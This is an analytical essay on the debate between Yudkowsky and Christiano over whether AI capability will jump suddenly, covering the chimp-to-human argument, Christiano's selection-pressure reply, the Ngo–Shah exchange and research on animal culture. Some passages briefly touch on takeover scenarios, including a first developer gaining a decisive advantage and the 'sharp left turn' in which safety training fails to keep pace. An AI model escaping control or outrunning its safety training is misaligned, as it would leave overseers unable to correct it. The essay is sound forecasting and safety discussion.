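# Christiano's changing-selection-pressures reply to the chimp-to-human argument for sudden AI progress

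## The chimp-to-human argument for a sudden jump in AI

The chimp-to-human argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) could become powerful suddenly. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago, and their brains follow the same basic plan. Yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, have settled every continent and walked on the Moon. Some writers infer that improving a mind adds only a little capability until it passes some threshold of intelligence, and then adds an enormous amount. If so, AI systems might also go from moderately capable to overwhelmingly powerful in a short time.

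The argument's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He made it in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and returned to the evolutionary evidence at length in 2013. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, rejected the inference in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", arguing that evolution was not selecting for the abilities in question. Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to transforming it.

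### What separates humans from chimpanzees

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Estimates vary by method, and the review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists dates from about 5 million to 10.6 million years ago. The argument is compatible with any of these dates, because animals have been evolving for over 500 million years and even the oldest date leaves the human line only about 2 percent of that time to diverge.

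In the argument, chimpanzees stand in for the common ancestor they share with humans, which nobody can observe. They have had as long to evolve since the split as we have, but they are a tolerable stand-in for brain size. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest members of the human line had brains of around 350 ml, a little smaller than those of living great apes, and *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age. That is a fourfold increase in some seven million years, with long periods of no growth. Measured from *Australopithecus*, a later relative with an ape-sized brain of about 450 ml, the increase is roughly threefold. *Messing with the mind*, a paper on human brain augmentation, points out that part of the increase accompanied larger bodies.

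Brain size is an unreliable guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 ml, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

People usually say that humans and chimps are 98 or 99 percent genetically similar; the American Museum of Natural History's *DNA* page gives 98.8. Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* explains that this figure counts only the stretches of DNA that line up between the two species. Scientific American's *Relative Distance* adds another 2.7 percent of difference from duplications and rearrangements to the 1.2 percent from changed single letters. That accounts for the 96 percent similarity that the US National Human Genome Research Institute announced in *New Genome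 Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005), and probably for the 95 percent in Yudkowsky's 2008 post. Yoo and colleagues found more divergence than earlier estimates, with between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome failing to align one-to-one with another. However, this range covers all the apes they compared, and some of it comes from the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA.

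None of these percentages measures how far the brains differ. A 1.2 percent difference across roughly three billion DNA letters is more than 35 million letters. Most of those differences probably have no effect, and a few in the right genes could matter more than all the rest. Anatomy is better evidence that the change in design was small, because the human brain has the same parts as other primate brains, in different proportions.

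The way natural selection works also gives a reason to expect a modest redesign. Individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants whose bearers leave more surviving offspring become common. Selection does not favor a change that would help only after five further changes until those changes have occurred. Selection is also slow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses two standard formulas. A mutation that raises expected offspring by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so, or roughly 20,000 years for humans. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but one that is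 useful only in the presence of another is not favored until the other has become common. A few hundred thousand generations are too few to build a complicated new organ of thought from scratch.

### Yudkowsky's version of 2008

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky expected foom mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own algorithms and so becomes better at rewriting them. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared this to compound interest. Steady effort from outside gives improvement in proportion to time, *y* = *mt*. When the improvement feeds back into the effort, the equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and growth is exponential.

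The human case was a separate consideration, since our ancestors made their leap without redesigning their own brains. Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, and compared a generally intelligent mind to a machine that reaches full power when someone fits the last gear.

Yudkowsky himself used the word "lightly", and gave reasons for it. Several million years is long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the human advantage might be the sum of many improvements rather than one decisive one. The image of a last gear cannot be literally right either, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had, so evolution never had a nearly finished machine missing one part. In another post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that modelling other individuals led to better self-modelling, then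 to language, then to politics, which increased the pressure to outwit rivals. As evidence on the other side, he cited the similar anatomy of the two brains and the sudden improvement in human artifacts some tens of thousands of years ago. He also allowed that all of this might not apply to AI, since programmers, not evolution, build it.

In an aside, he suggested that motivation may have changed, with more curious individuals using existing brainpower for new purposes. If so, he would not expect the jump to recur in AI, and he would expect AI to be useful at an earlier stage than human evolution suggests. So even in 2008, the inference from humans to AI depended on what had caused the human jump.

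### The argument as premises

Put formally, the argument runs as follows.

1. A small change in brain design, in a short time by evolutionary standards, gave humans a huge gain in capability over their ape-like ancestors.
2. The size of that gain reveals something about intelligence itself: at some point on the way to better minds, small improvements in design bring very large improvements in what the mind can do.
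3. AI researchers are searching the same kind of space of possible minds, and will come to a similar point.
4. So AI may also make a sudden jump in capability.

The argument suggests that AI may make a sudden jump, but does not prove that it will. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), which examines Christiano's reply, treats the speed of the human gains as support for expecting rapid gains in AI at some point, and calls the arguments on the subject speculative. Human evolution is also only one example, so it cannot show how large the jump would be or when it would come.

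The argument depends a good deal on what "capability" means in premise 1. Judging by the evidence above, brain design changed modestly. Individual ability changed more, though it is hard to say how much more. A human can learn what the number thirty-seven is, and some humans can learn linear algebra. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would learn linear algebra in a million years, even with a device that copied skills directly from one chimpanzee brain to another. The power of groups changed most. Moon landings and nuclear weapons, the usual examples of the gap, are the work of large societies with writing and centuries of stored knowledge.

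These changes happened at different times. Human brains were largest late in the Old Stone Age and have shrunk somewhat since, while farming, writing and science all came later. So most of the rise in group power came after brains had stopped growing. Comparing the moon landing with a threefold increase in brain volume sets an effect at the level of societies against a cause at the level of individuals. It leaves out whatever connects the two, which on some accounts is mainly culture.

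Yudkowsky acknowledged this difficulty in 2013. He noted that whatever share of the human advantage we credit to larger populations or to writing, we cannot also credit to better brains. He then gave the opposing case, that humans may have benefited mostly from numbers, from language and from crossing a threshold into abstract thought, which are gains that a species makes only once. If so, a better brain than ours might not have as large an advantage over us as we have over chimpanzees. He replied that he could believe in such thresholds, but not that all of them lay in the past. A computer program might, unlike humans, copy skills from one mind to another and add computing capacity when a problem demands it. This is a fair reply to the claim that no large gains remain, but it does not show that the remaining gains will arrive suddenly.

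### What the 2013 paper adds

The later paper relies less on a threshold and more on the rate at which effort turns into intelligence. Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue against the view that each step up in intelligence takes far more effort than the one before, so that any self-improving AI would soon stall. By his dates, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He admitted that these are just named points in the fossil record, and that nobody has measured how much cognitive improvement falls between them. Still, he thought brain size appeared to have grown at a steady or slightly accelerating rate.

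His stronger evidence is that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had done little to help our ancestors reproduce, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work on less food. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have kept producing enough additional offspring to make up for the energy it used. By his figure, brains grew only about fourfold, which is evidence against any theory that a modest gain in intelligence needs a hundred times the hardware.

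This argument differs from the one about the last gear because it doesn't require a jump in past returns. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky expects an explosion when an AI takes over the work of improving itself, and steady past returns are enough for that. The paper even weakens the 2008 suggestion. Yudkowsky thinks selection on the brain probably grew stronger as our ancestors came to rely more on intelligence. If so, the great distance between humans and chimpanzees may have taken a great deal of selection, with no point at which a little selection achieved a lot.

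Yudkowsky also defends arguing from evolution to engineering. Engineers can picture a whole design and work backwards from a goal, but evolution can't, which is why living things have almost never evolved a freely rotating wheel. He concludes that what was easy for natural selection should be at least as easy for engineers. He says he would be astonished if researchers who had taken eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* needed ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach the first and less than two million more to reach the second. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have.

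He names an exception. Chess programs beat people without playing as people do, and their skill does not carry over to other tasks. If researchers matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks with methods like these, they would not have built the underlying intelligence, and the remaining step to human ability might take them a long time. Premise 3 is therefore more likely to hold for AI systems that work like animal minds than for systems that only match animals' abilities.

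### Sudden, fast and slow

People in this debate use "fast" and "sudden" loosely, but the words mean different things. Progress is continuous, even if it is very fast, when a measure of it improves without jumps far above its past trend. A discontinuity is a single advance that lifts the measure far above that trend. Its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate, so an advance equal to ten years of earlier progress is a ten-year discontinuity.

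Whether AI progress looks sudden also depends on which measure one picks. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its IQ grows along a smooth curve, but the rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing nearly 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The four-year interval must be complete because any one-year doubling also falls inside some four-year period. If growth stayed at 3 percent and output then doubled in twelve months, output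 would also have doubled over the four years ending with that burst, but those four years would not have finished before the burst began, so the takeoff would count as fast.

"Slow" is relative here, since an economy growing at 19 percent a year would already be unlike anything in modern experience. Ngo remarks that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast. Christiano also gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

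The same essay works out what the human case would mean if AI followed evolution's timetable. It allows seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared, are scaled to the decades since AI research began in the mid-1950s, those seven million years become about one year. An AI at the level of a chimpanzee could hardly double the world's output, so there would be no four-year doubling beforehand and the takeoff would be fast. The essay calls the comparison forced, and AI research need not keep evolution's proportions. Taken literally, though, the analogy predicts a world that looks fairly ordinary until shortly before AI overtakes us.

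Christiano and Yudkowsky largely agree that progress will be extremely rapid once AI is well beyond human ability. They disagree about the years before that, particularly about whether weaker AI will already have changed the world when very powerful AI arrives. If it has, governments and companies will have seen the danger coming, researchers will have tested their safety methods on slightly less capable systems, and the outcome will depend on many competing actors. If very powerful AI instead arrives suddenly in a fairly ordinary world, researchers would need to have methods for controlling it ready in advance, with little chance for trial and error, and whoever built it first could end up deciding a great deal alone.

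## Christiano's reply, premise by premise

Christiano accepts that a small change in brain design gave our ancestors an enormous gain in capability, but he denies that the gain reveals much about intelligence. Chimpanzees live by finding food, avoiding danger and dealing with other chimpanzees, so selection did little to make them good at designing technology, doing science or building up a culture. The two sets of abilities overlap a little, which is the only reason evolution eventually produced humans. But they differ enough that some simple change to a chimp might make it far better at science, even though selection had never favored that change. In contrast, people who build AI will try to make it useful from the start.

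He made this case in a few paragraphs of "Takeoff speeds" under the heading "Humans vs. chimps". Ngo quotes them at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls the reply the changing-selection-pressures argument. It has four premises:

1. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture.
2. If it had been, the gains in those abilities would have come more gradually.
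3. AI developers select for usefulness all along.
4. The trait that a process selects for changes gradually, while other traits can change very fast.

Ngo's restatement keeps only premises 2 and 3. He also focuses on culture, because nearly all intellectual work builds on other people's knowledge and because a primitive culture is easier to picture than a primitive science. Premise 1 is the least disputed of the four. In an online chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage and agreed that natural selection had not optimized either species to be useful in this sense (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

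### Two limits of evolution

An obvious objection to premise 1 is that evolution always selects for fitness, and humans have been so fit that they have taken over the world. Evolution therefore seems to have been selecting for the relevant abilities. Christiano replies that evolution has two limits.

Natural selection responds only to the offspring that an ability brings now, however much the ability may matter to an animal's distant descendants. Suppose, for illustration, that a mutation makes a chimp a slightly better teacher and raises its expected offspring by 0.1 percent. By the formulas in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, the mutation has a 0.2 percent chance of spreading through a population of half a million, and would take about 26,000 generations to do so, whether or not it is the first step toward a civilization.

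Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, while many of the gains from human intelligence go to groups. A group whose members teach one another will do far better than one whose members don't. But teaching takes up the teacher's time and benefits the pupils, some of whom are a rival's children. Christiano thinks individuals barely benefit from passing on what they know to the next generation.

This second limit fits culture much better than it fits making tools or outwitting a rival, where the clever individual keeps most of the benefit. The growth of brains that use so much energy suggests that individuals did gain from extra thinking. Christiano himself puts most weight on culture. In a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he guessed that monkeys would never build a spacefaring civilization, however long we left them. He attributed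 this less to stupidity than to how monkeys live together and imitate one another, and how often they forget what an earlier monkey had learned.

### Was intelligence never the target, or did the target shift?

Christiano's paragraphs contain two accounts of the human jump. In the first, evolution never selected for the abilities behind technology, which arose as a by-product of selection for something else. In the second, selection pressures shifted. As a species and its surroundings change, a skill that used to be worthless can become valuable, perhaps quite quickly, and selection then starts to favor it strongly.

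If evolution never selected for intelligence, the evolutionary record can't show how such selection would go. If selection shifted toward intelligence during the last few million years of the human line, that period suggests that intelligence improves quickly, by evolutionary standards, once selection favors it, but doesn't settle whether it improves smoothly.

Sammy Martin's 2020 paraphrase goes further than either account. Martin says that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence until very recently, and that progress was continuous once that selection began. Christiano's paragraphs don't include the second claim. Establishing it would require a record of how cognitive ability rose over those few million years, which fossil skulls and stone tools don't provide. A commenter on *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay critical of Christiano, makes the more defensible claim that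 progress after the shift *could* have been continuous but fast. The commenter concludes that evolution doesn't tell us much about AI either way.

Christiano says that nothing like the shift will happen to AI projects. He adds that something similar often does happen within a single training run, as the training procedure adjusts a system in small steps, but not to the machine learning community as a whole. So it matters what we compare evolution to. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about this in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), and Christiano offered two comparisons. Evolution might be like a training run that produces humans, or like a designer of learning algorithms, with each human lifetime as a run of the algorithm. He said that neither comparison is that great and that he leans on both. If evolution is like a training run, then by his own account one AI system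 might go through a human-style jump during training. Continuity would then depend on whether developers had already built and used systems nearly as good.

### An AI at the chimp stage

The reply implies that an AI with roughly a chimpanzee's raw ability would already be very useful, even though a chimpanzee is nearly useless as an engineer, because the AI's developers would have directed that ability toward useful work. Christiano has said that such an AI would look nothing like a chimp, and that in 2018 it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else.

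In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano ranked animals by brain size, from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with each step roughly a tenfold increase. He said an AI that could learn and move as well as a crow could load trucks, run warehouses and work on building sites. He guessed that such jobs make up 10 to 25 percent of the US economy.

Christiano also made the more surprising suggestion that a crow-sized mind built for science might beat humans at science. He argued by analogy with chess, which people once thought required the whole of human intelligence. A chess program can beat any human with far less computation than an insect's brain uses, because all of the program's computation goes into chess. Science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but Christiano said that nobody knows how much better, so his suggestion is only a possibility.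 The prediction about chimp-stage AI doesn't depend on it.

Christiano did not rule out a jump. He said that if AI goes through something like the human transition, it will happen much earlier, and the result will be considerably dumber than a human. This is easier to defend than the claim that there will be no jump, because it can hold even if some design makes a mind general all at once. The jump would matter less because developers would find that design while their systems were still weak.

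Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that the first general AI would be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. He objected to the next claim Christiano needs, that such systems would transform the economy over a period of years before anything much stronger appeared. Once someone has a working general system, they can give it a hundred times more computing power, and nothing in the reply shows that the result would take years to become dangerous. A young AI might also have skills that no early human had, such as writing code.

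In the interview, Christiano imagined only about a year between AI that learns as well as a crow and AI that has taken over science from humans. He said the speed of progress, not any special change around the human level, drew him most toward a fast takeoff. If AI advanced by the equivalent of a doubling in brain size every three months, it would take only months to go from a barely useful system to one that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

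### Weak evidence, or a forecast?

Christiano draws two conclusions. The first, which the four premises are meant to support, is that the human case tells us little about AI. The second is that AI progress will be continuous, and for this he also needs evidence about how technologies usually develop. Someone could accept the first conclusion and still expect a sudden jump for a different reason, such as an AI that rewrites its own code.

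His evidence for the second conclusion is historical. He told 80,000 Hours that people built bad computers before fast ones, and weak, unreliable explosives before powerful ones. He thinks this pattern is most dependable for things that people are working hard to improve. The number of books in the world once shot up, because nobody had been trying to increase it and books suddenly became an efficient way of doing something. He would not expect a similar jump in the speed at which information travels, because people did care about that. He gave no data for these examples. He named nuclear weapons as the strongest exception, though he thinks people exaggerate how sudden the advance was.

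In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave much the same answer to the chimp-to-human argument as Christiano did. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-like breadth.) The group argued that evolution was selecting for the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, and that by this standard it is unclear that humans are unusually far ahead of their earlier relatives. It also doubted that humans owe their success mainly to better individual minds, since language and other innovations make groups more intelligent.

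It then asked how often any technology makes a large jump. It had verified around five jumps that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and it knew of several other likely cases. It concluded that the base rate is extremely low and that no argument it had seen supported a much higher rate for AI. It had not finished its search, and it called the question open.

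This record supports Christiano's forecast better than it supports premise 4. AI Impacts left out measures that nobody is trying to improve (its example is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns). That makes sense for a forecast about useful AI, but it means the group did not compare things people try to improve with things they ignore. It also did not say how many trends it had searched, so how rare jumps are is partly a matter of judgment.

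AI Impacts offered a reason why value should change more smoothly than technical performance. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and would charge accordingly. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because buyers would pay far more for the better gun. Nuclear weapons roughly fit this pattern, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump. AI Impacts called this a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supported it.

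Christiano is far from certain of the forecast. In 2018 he gave about a one-in-four chance that whoever develops advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and thought others might say two in three. In 2021 he gave about 30 percent to a fast takeoff and 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky expects. In 2023 he told Patel that he gave 20 or 30 percent to a very fast takeoff driven by improvements in software. These are probabilities of different events, so they don't show that he changed his mind.

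### How much the human case can change our minds

Christiano also says that the prior probability of his story (how likely it seemed before we considered the human jump) limits how much the human case can teach us about the nature of intelligence.

Call intelligence *jumpy* if, at some point, small improvements in design naturally bring enormous gains. Let *s* be the prior probability that Christiano's story is true if intelligence is not jumpy. If the story is true, we should expect something like the human jump anyway. So the chance of seeing such a jump without jumpy intelligence is at least *s*, and the chance of seeing it with jumpy intelligence can't be more than 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

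odds of jumpiness after the evidence = odds before × P(human jump | jumpy) / P(human jump | not jumpy) ≤ odds before × 1/*s*

Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 20 percent probability that intelligence is jumpy, or odds of 1 to 4. If *s* is 0.5, the human case can at most double those odds, to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. If *s* is 0.05, it can multiply them by up to twenty, to 5 to 1, or 83 percent. Christiano's story therefore prevents a large update only if we found it fairly plausible to begin with.

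The calculation assumes that a human-sized jump is nearly certain if the story is true. If the jump has only an even chance, the limit doubles to 2/*s*, and the 33 percent becomes 50 percent. The limit also applies to the nature of intelligence, not directly to AI. Developers might overlook something simple and valuable for years, as evolution did on Christiano's account, and AI could then jump even if his story about evolution is right.

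Yudkowsky responded that a theory often doesn't deserve a high prior if it explains away the few awkward facts we have. In effect, he thinks *s* is small. But biologists already knew much of Christiano's story, including that selection has no foresight and works mostly through individuals, so that part wasn't invented to rescue a forecast about AI. The doubtful part is premise 2, that these limits account for a jump as large as the human one, and Ngo has questioned it in detail.

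### The argument from ignorance

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that there is "an argument from ignorance at the core of all this". As he reads it, Christiano points out that evolution and AI development are different, infers that AI might turn out differently, and then returns to assuming that progress is smooth. Yudkowsky says one could write a mirror image of the essay that treated a fast takeoff as the default and found reasons to doubt each argument for a slow one. He wanted Christiano to explain, as Yudkowsky himself had tried to in 2013, how effort turns into intelligence, what curve fits the human case, and how that curve changes when humans do the work.

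He also thinks we know more than Christiano allows. Whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case shows that a small change to some possible mind designs opens up many fields at once, from metallurgy to nuclear physics. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* adds that evolution moves only in small steps, so a sudden rise in ability along its path suggests that some small design changes produce large gains. Developers who are looking for improvements might be more likely than evolution to find such changes.

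The charge of ignorance doesn't undermine Christiano's more modest conclusion. If a drug trial changed the patients' diet as well as their medicine, a critic wouldn't need a rival theory of the disease to say that we can learn little about the medicine from the trial. The human case is similar because human ability rose sharply under a kind of selection that AI developers won't use.

The complaint has more force against the forecast of continuous progress. The history of technology gives Christiano evidence for his default, but he has to assume that AI belongs with most other technologies and not with the exceptions. Yudkowsky offers counterexamples such as Bitcoin: nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He picked his cases because they were sudden, so they can't show how common sudden changes are, but they do show that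 a nearly complete design can have almost none of the final effect. Yudkowsky also conceded that selecting for generality should make it grow at least somewhat differently than it did in evolution.

Christiano already assumes that there are steep places among possible minds, since his reply relies on simple changes that would have made chimps much better at science. He and Yudkowsky differ over when AI developers will reach them. In the chat, Christiano said that the size of a jump depends on whether developers build the first version of something before or after it would be a really big deal. He thinks they usually build it somewhat before, when it is not yet very useful, and then improve it gradually. He said that individual projects will often improve suddenly when their developers learn a trick they were missing, but that the best systems in the field will not, because their developers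 have already used the easy improvements.

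## Would selection for intelligence have made human progress gradual?

Yudkowsky accepts premise 1, that evolution was not selecting for technology, science or culture, but still thinks we can learn something about possible minds from the human case. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, yet much the same brains later built nuclear plants. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection cannot have prepared any species for each of these separately, because no animal had ever needed them. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it added fairly few between the common ancestor and us. He therefore claims that a small change to some possible designs opens up many fields at once or, as he put it, brings "a lump of capability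 out the other side".

This claim can still hold if premise 1 is true, because what a brain can do does not depend on why its genes spread. Similarly, mold killed the bacteria in one of Alexander Fleming's dishes even though he was not looking for an antibiotic. But an accidental discovery doesn't tell us how long a deliberate search would have taken, or what else it would have found first. Yudkowsky's claim therefore leaves open when AI researchers would find such a design. Only as an illustration, he described a mind that has perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills, as chimps do, and then gains the ability to reflect on its own thinking. He also granted that the AI systems of 2021, trained on huge amounts of data, had a broad but shallow kind of generality that no animal has, and that technology of this kind might follow a more gradual path.

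He does reject premise 2, that the gains would have come more gradually if evolution had been selecting for them. He thinks evolution never passed through creatures 95 percent as general as humans with 10 percent of the impact because cognitive technology doesn't work that way, whatever evolution selects for. He asks where we can find a primate that drives a car with only ten times a human's accident rate. But every species between the common ancestor and ourselves is extinct, including *Homo erectus*, which might have been able to drive badly but passably.

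Both sides can use premise 1. If intelligence arose without selection for it, a search aimed at intelligence might find weak versions first and improve them step by step, as Christiano expects. But it might also find intelligence quickly and easily, since evolution produced it with only a few changes to an ape, even without selecting for it. The case for gradual progress therefore depends on premise 2.

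### Why other animals lack advanced culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo tests premise 2 by asking whether simple changes to chimps, or to other animals, would make them much better at accumulating culture. He puts the chance at 50 percent. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, found the question odd because humans could not have evolved without such changes. Ngo explained that he meant changes that moderate selection for culture alone could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, without larger brains or better social skills. If such changes exist, evolution took an indirect path and passed over something useful, as Christiano believes. If they don't, culture may be of little use, or unattainable, until a mind is nearly human in other respects.

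Ngo thinks chimps have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills. They lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. No other animal has even a simple language, including parrots, which can pronounce words. He considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

1. Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to a species whose other skills are well below ours (40 percent).
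2. They would be useful, but natural selection does not directly favor them (45 percent).
3. They are too complex for such a species to acquire (15 percent).

The lack of direct selection is the explanation that helps Christiano most. Language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, while selection acts mainly on individuals. Speakers may also lie, and listeners may never reciprocate. But Ngo notes that many altruistic behaviors evolved despite such obstacles, for example by starting among relatives, and that the biologist Kevin Laland thinks language began this way. If chimps evolved altruism, it is hard to see why they did not also evolve a simple culture, which would have been even more useful. Ngo kept his estimate at 45 percent because he could imagine chimps acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

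If cultural skills were too complex to evolve without certain other abilities, selection for them would have achieved little until those abilities were in place, and might then have worked quickly. AI developers could likewise want a skill for years and then suddenly be able to add it.

To support the idea that culture was not useful, Ngo gives an example based on work by Lewis and Laland. Suppose one animal learns a skill from another, a third learns it from the second, and so on. If each attempt at copying succeeds with probability *p*, and the chain ends at the first failure, the chain lasts 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average. That is 10 attempts at 90 percent accuracy and 20 at 95 percent. Improving accuracy from 50 to 55 percent only lengthens the chain from 2 attempts to about 2.2. A species whose memory and attention slowly improved might therefore gain little from culture for a long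 time and then a great deal.

The formula describes a curve that steepens without a break. If accuracy rises by a steady number of percentage points, the chain lengthens very rapidly as accuracy nears 100%. If the error rate instead halves at regular intervals, the chain doubles at those same intervals.

A commenter on Ngo's post objected that some skills are harder to copy than others. For example, catching a fish is easier to learn by watching than building a house. Even if each skill suddenly becomes easy to pass on at some level of ability, that level differs between skills, so the number of skills a group can keep alive may grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that his example was not conclusive. He replied that accurate copying matters more in cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that people pass on and improve over generations, because some skills are prerequisites for others, so a group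 that loses fire also loses pottery.

### What chimpanzees can copy

Recent experiments count against the idea that copying is too complex for chimps. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a puzzle box full of peanuts. To get a reward, a chimp had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned to do it after watching a skilled chimp at least nine times. Many never learned, including one that watched 406 times.

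This shows that chimps can copy a skill they had failed to invent, but not that they improve such skills over generations. To look for such improvement, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, compared genetic traces of migration with the behaviors that different chimpanzee populations share. They found a few cases of cumulative culture. According to UZH News' *chimpanzee culture*, a University of Zurich account of the work, females had often migrated between sites with complex toolsets and sites with simpler versions, which suggests that chimps built the complex sets by adding to the simple ones. Gunasekaram and colleagues propose that chimp culture stayed rudimentary because groups had little contact, and that early humans moved between groups more. If so, some of the human advantage came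 from more contact between groups rather than better brains.

Traditions also change in species much further from us. A young Japanese macaque began washing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953, according to *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, and within a decade macaques were dipping them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, there is so far only tentative evidence that other animals' traditions become more efficient or complex over generations. One example in the paper is bighorn sheep that people moved to new ranges. They did not migrate at first, but over several generations they became better at following the spring grass uphill.

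Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain our success. This weakens the case for treating copying accuracy as the decisive threshold. They think the important difference is that human culture can keep expanding into new kinds of things, and they suggest a cognitive basis for this. That ability is close to what Yudkowsky means by generality, so their account is compatible with his idea that a small change can open many fields.

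### Breeding monkeys for civilization

Shah mainly objects to Ngo's idea that evolution overlooked something. He gives the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand general relativity, and learns it far faster than a beginner because physics has already taught him so much mathematics. His ability at algebra jumps while his physics improves steadily. It would be strange to call his late start in algebra an oversight, since he was studying physics. Likewise, Shah says, evolution was selecting for reproduction, not culture. He would rather drop words like "trying" and "dumb" and talk only about what gets selected.

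Ngo answered that culture eventually helps reproduction greatly, so one can describe evolution either as selecting for something else or as selecting poorly for fitness. Shah agreed that both descriptions are accurate but thought the second unhelpful. He asked whether a monkey with a mutation for slightly more culture would have more offspring.

His question also affects the "not useful" explanation. A skill that doesn't help a monkey's offspring may still be a step toward civilization, and someone selecting for civilization would keep it. The explanation counts against Christiano only if early versions of the skill would also be useless to that person.

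The physicist example shows that a jump in an unselected ability is unsurprising. It also makes premise 2 plausible, since people who study algebra from the start do improve gradually, but whether brains improve the same way is the point in dispute. Ngo proposed a thought experiment that addresses this more directly. We breed monkeys, in each generation choosing those that seem to be making the most progress toward a technological civilization, until they build one. Ngo asked whether their progress would be much smoother than ours was, and leaned slightly toward no. Shah said yes, at least if the breeder could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo chose monkeys because chimps might already have evolved so far that a sharp jump was unavoidable.

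Animal breeding gives some support to Shah. The standard formula is *R* = *h*²*S*, where *R* is the change per generation, *h*² is the heritable share of the variation, and *S* is the parents' advantage over the average. If the chosen parents score 10 points above average and *h*² is 0.3, their offspring will average 3 points above it, and the breeder can repeat this for as long as the animals vary. But the formula applies only to a trait in which the animals already differ, and monkeys don't measurably differ in how close they are to building a city. This is why Shah's argument needs the condition about early signs, which requires a breeder who knows which signs matter. The formula also doesn't predict how much more the monkeys could do with each extra point.

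### Culture as the cause of the jump

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, offers a different explanation of the human jump in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with.) On Pope's account, nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime disappears when it dies, and only genes carry information forward. Brains had been improving smoothly, but the improvement mattered little until human culture let people build on what the previous generation had learned.

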